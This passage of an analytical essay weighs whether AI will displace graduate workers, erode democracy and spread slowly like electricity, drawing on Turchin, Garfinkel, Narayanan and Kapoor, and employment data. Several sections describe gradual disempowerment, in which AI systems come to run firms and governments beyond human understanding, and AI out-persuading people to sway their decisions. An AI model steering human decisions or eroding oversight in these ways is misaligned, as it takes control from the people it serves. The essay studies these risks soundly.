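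Turchin points out that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were lawyers, but so were many people who never joined a revolution. To judge how much unemployed lawyers contribute to unrest, a researcher would also have to study countries that had too many lawyers and remained peaceful. Turchin accepts that the number of Americans in the most rebellious age group is falling, but he doesn't think age is the most important cause of unrest.

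Automating 44 per cent of legal work also wouldn't necessarily put 44 per cent of lawyers out of work. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, each side will need lawyers to deal with the other's filings. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes arms races of this kind in legal services and scientific research.

Jedlička agrees with Turchin that the workers AI displaces may be better at organising than those displaced in the past, because many are highly skilled. He mentions the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. But the screenwriters had a union, and the studios still needed them. Striking is much less effective for workers no employer needs, so displaced workers would have to rely on politics.

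Turchin's mechanism requires that AI eliminate many graduate jobs, that the people who lose them cannot find comparable ones, and that enough of these people organise against a government that can neither suppress them nor buy them off. The employment data provide evidence only about the loss of jobs.

### What has happened to graduate jobs?

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use American payroll records to compare young workers in occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as software development and customer service, with young workers in other occupations. In August 2026 they reported no widespread displacement of workers, but they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

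The gap of about 19 per cent could arise without employers dismissing a fifth of their young programmers. It would be the same size if employment in the exposed jobs stayed at 100 while employment in the other jobs grew from 100 to 123. Employers can also open a gap by hiring fewer beginners.

Remote work might explain some of the gap. People can do many of the jobs most exposed to AI from home, and beginners are harder to train from a distance. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers at a large company received more comments on their code when they sat near their teammates, and that this mattered most for the less experienced engineers. A company whose staff work from home might therefore prefer experienced recruits, whether or not it uses AI.

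If remote work is responsible for the gap, it should have started to open in 2020, when offices closed, and it should be small in jobs that people have to do in person. If AI is responsible, the gap should have opened after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and it should also appear among exposed jobs that don't suit remote work. In the first version of their study, in 2025, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that the decline began after late 2022 and remained when they left out jobs suited to remote work, which favours the AI explanation. Interest rates were also rising at the time, and technology companies were cutting back after a hiring boom, but they found a decline even when they compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm.

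Software engineering is a useful test because AI has advanced furthest there. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing, perhaps slightly more slowly than before. He divides the job into rough thirds: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it, maintaining it and being accountable when it fails. If AI made writing the code instant but the other two-thirds took as long as before, an engineer could do 1.5 times as much work in a week. Employment would then fall only if customers wanted less than 1.5 times as much software as before.

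Narayanan's interviewer, Yascha Mounk, asked why AI wouldn't learn to do the other two-thirds within a few years. By definition, advanced AI could do most of them. Current employment in software is therefore good evidence about AI that writes code but much weaker evidence about advanced AI.

A 23-year-old who can't find a first job in a law firm never had a place in an elite to lose. The senior partners may benefit, since AI can do the work they used to give to beginners. If the pattern in the payroll data continued, established professionals would keep their power for some time while fewer young people joined them, and Turchin's counter-elite would come from the people left out.

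### Is democracy a passing phase?

Garfinkel has made two separate arguments that democracy will probably decline over the next several centuries. The first relies on the historical base rate. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two hundred. Two centuries is not long for a social trend. Some Greek city-states were close to democratic for a couple of centuries before the trend reversed. Witch-hunting took off in Europe in the early sixteenth century, killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people, and had almost disappeared by the early eighteenth. Other trends have lasted much longer, including the spread of Christianity and Islam and the rise of states themselves. Garfinkel estimated a chance of about four in five that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people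 will live in democracies.

One critic objected that this argument uses two reference classes and has good evidence for only one. Dictatorship is clearly the usual form of government among past states. But Garfinkel gave only examples, not a count, to support his claim that trends often reverse after two centuries, and he could have found those examples even if 95 per cent of such trends survived. The critic suggested staying closer to even odds until someone had counted how many trends reverse. Garfinkel welcomed the idea of a database of historical trends, but warned that short-lived trends in older periods may have left fewer records.

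A simple rule that the astrophysicist Richard Gott popularised shows how much the time frame matters. If we are looking at a trend at a random moment in its life, then:

Chance of lasting at least T more years = age / (age + T)

The rule gives a 200-year-old trend a 200/1,200 chance, or about 17 per cent, of lasting another thousand years, and an 89 per cent chance of lasting another 25. The first figure is close to Garfinkel's estimate, although he didn't use the rule. The rule ignores everything else that historians know about a trend, and it would have given Christianity, at 200 years old, only a one-in-ten chance of surviving until now. Still, a forecaster can accept Garfinkel's base rate and have little reason to expect democracy to decline in the next few decades, unless they can identify a mechanism that would cause an early decline.

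### When rulers stop needing people

Garfinkel's second argument takes a mechanism from Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that industrialisation gave elites less reason to fear voters and made it riskier to refuse them the vote. He describes the present as a period between industrialisation and widespread automation when conditions happen to suit democracy.

Automation would change those conditions. If machines do nearly all the work, strikes would threaten nobody. If machines also replace soldiers and police, citizens would gain nothing by resisting conscription, and a government could break up a protest without relying on people who may sympathise with the protesters. Elites would also have more to lose from elections. Most people might live on welfare payments while a few lived on their investments, so voters would have more to gain from redistribution, and they could take the owners' wealth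 with less disruption to production. Schools for the poor would no longer give employers better workers. Garfinkel would bet against democracy, though he doesn't trust any theory of democracy very far because such theories are so hard to confirm.

*Tearing at the Seams?*, a literature review by von Knebel (2026), reaches a similar conclusion for partly different reasons. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for the rise of democracy, and gives more weight to governments' need for recruits. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars, when governments were asking ordinary people to risk their lives. He also lists reasons democracies have lasted: better economic performance, success in war and better use of information. He thinks the advantage in information is the one AI is most likely to remove. Soviet planners couldn't process enough information to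 run an economy well from the centre, and AI might let a dictator do so.

His case against fear of revolt as a cause of democratization is weak. He notes that countries where many citizens own guns aren't especially democratic, but the British rioters of the early 1830s frightened Parliament with very few guns. He also set revolutions aside and focused on transitions that leaders began or helped, so it is not surprising that leaders' interests explain so much in his review. He does acknowledge that democracy is too recent to provide much data.

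Oil states are perhaps the closest thing to a present-day test, because their rulers get much of their income without needing their citizens' labour. Von Knebel cites research finding that countries with oil-based economies are more likely to slide back into authoritarian rule. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil in the North Sea and remains one. Citizens who already have the vote can use it to decide who gets the oil money, but others may never be in a position to demand the vote. Garfinkel's theory is better at explaining why elites extended the vote than how they would take it away. Taking it away would carry its own risks while elites still needed people to enforce the change.

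The mechanism also requires AI to replace armed personnel, not only office workers. Advanced AI as defined here does cognitive work, so a ruler would also need drones or robots, and people or machines to maintain them. Cheap drones might help rebels too. Von Knebel cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within two decades, which would give rulers a new reason to fear revolt.

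AI companies may inherit some of the soldiers' power to refuse orders. Mowshowitz's *AI #156 Part 1* reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to agree to all legal uses of their systems. Anthropic accepted military uses, including weapons, but refused fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon threatened to cancel its contract and label the company a supply-chain risk. Mowshowitz thought the label would substantially damage American military readiness, which suggests that the government already depended somewhat on the company. But a government can threaten one company more easily than an army of conscripts, and it can look for another supplier, much as a king could hire another scribe.

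### Losing control without a coup

In Garfinkel's argument, some people gain what others lose. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a process that could leave even the people at the top without control. Jedlička summarises the scenario as a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, as AI systems become more capable than human experts in one field after another.

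This could happen without anyone planning it. Suppose companies replace their managers with AI because rivals have done so and are cutting prices. More of the government's revenue then comes from companies that employ few people, so the government has less reason to care what workers want. Officials use AI to keep up with the companies, and after some years few officials understand the decisions well enough to overrule them. People who dislike the result also get most of their news and entertainment from AI systems. Each step makes the next one easier, and institutions gradually stop serving human interests. In the terms used here, this would be elite displacement without a new human elite forming.

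History supports only part of this account. Many rulers have neglected people they didn't need, but none have become unnecessary to the institutions they ran.

Jedlička objects that hardly anybody fights back in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, which includes feedback that makes each loss of control worse but none that slows it down. He points to the Luddites and the farm labourers' riots of the 1830s, and he expects AI to divide societies into people whose livelihoods depend on it and people who have lost theirs to it. He also expects outcomes to vary by place, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Communist Party can control how AI spreads in China.

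Jedlička is right that the omission matters, though his examples give mixed support. Neither group stopped the machines, but the labourers' riots helped reformers win seats, so resistance can affect who has power without stopping a technology. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will strengthen the security forces enough to contain a revolution. If they are right, people would have to win concessions while governments still needed them as soldiers and workers, so the conflict Jedlička expects would matter most if it came early.

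### Will AI spread as slowly as electricity?

How much time people have depends partly on how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that the history of earlier general-purpose technologies is a good guide to how it will spread. They also class electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small.

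They distinguish several stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Individuals and firms then adopt the products, and eventually organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a much better model doesn't lead a hospital to reorganise its wards or a parliament to change the law much sooner.

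American factories show why the later stages can take so long. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big savings came after they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the factory around the flow of work, which often required a new building and new habits. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, and that their share took about two more decades to reach half. The economist Tyler Cowen makes the same comparison in *Human life in a post AGI world talk*, and says the United States took forty years to distribute electricity in the best way.

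The evidence for slow spread is suggestive so far. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators of a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. In July 2026 it found no decisive evidence of such a change. That result is consistent with slow spread, but also with a fast change that hadn't yet begun.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after these came out. They distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which requires people to change what they do. But they also noted that use of the thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so one product change removed a barrier that had looked like a slow-changing human habit.

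Bartha's method is useful here because the reasons for electricity's slow spread are fairly clear and a forecaster can check whether each applies to AI. Two of the main causes of delay are weaker for AI. First, factories needed expensive new equipment, while most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. Second, factories needed engineers and managers who could work out how to reorganise production, and advanced AI could do much of that thinking itself.

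Greater AI capability doesn't by itself remove the delays caused by law, accountability and vested interests. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century although the drawbacks are obvious. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly complain that writers on very advanced AI treat it as something that will dissolve human institutions. The analogy with electricity should therefore work best for hospitals, courts and other heavily regulated organisations and, as Mounk suggested to Narayanan, worst for new companies designed around AI from the start.

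### A technology that does research

The larger difference from electricity is that AI might help to invent its successors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that people might soon build a system smart enough to develop the next one, starting recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps to make a better one. Earlier technologies also helped researchers, as when printing gave astronomers accurate tables and computers did their calculations, but no historical case shows what happens when a technology helps to invent its own successors.

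Self-improvement could still fade out. A reader commenting on an article by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, gives the example of runners. If one generation cuts 4 seconds from the record for the mile, the next cuts 2, and each later generation cuts half as much as the one before, the total cut will never exceed 8 seconds. By contrast, if each generation of AI were 50 per cent more capable than the last, the tenth improvement would leave it about 58 times as capable as the first system. A forecaster can't tell which of these patterns to expect just from the fact that AI contributes to AI research.

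Which mechanisms apply may depend on where AI progress happens. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligent AI largely inside its own laboratory. Slow adoption won't hold AI back if researchers can make most of the progress in the lab, but if AI has to learn from real use in hospitals and offices, it can't improve much faster than those places adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI lie outside the systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a brilliant AI chemist would still have to wait for the results of a two-year drug trial.

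Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said their framework holds "unless and until" there is some such break with the past. He doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

The evidence on how well AI can do research is mixed. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figure warrants caution. Kirgis and colleagues ran a more independent test in 2026 by giving AI agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two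 cases from one summer can't show how long AI agents will keep falling short.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI had out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interests, so the prediction hasn't clearly failed. But persuasive AI is a problem for the view that people will keep control simply because they make the final decisions, since it could influence those decisions.

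*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan foresees chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI advisers. Such systems would be close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. A company whose human chief executive always follows the AI's advice would look normal on paper, but we could learn very little about it from most of the history of electricity.

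The slow spread of AI through the economy also does not rule out a fast change in who holds power. Kamehameha needed Western weapons for only one army, whereas electricity had to reach most factories before it could transform national output. A government that automated its police, or a company whose AI did useful research a year before anyone else's, could gain a great deal of power while most offices still worked much as they do now.
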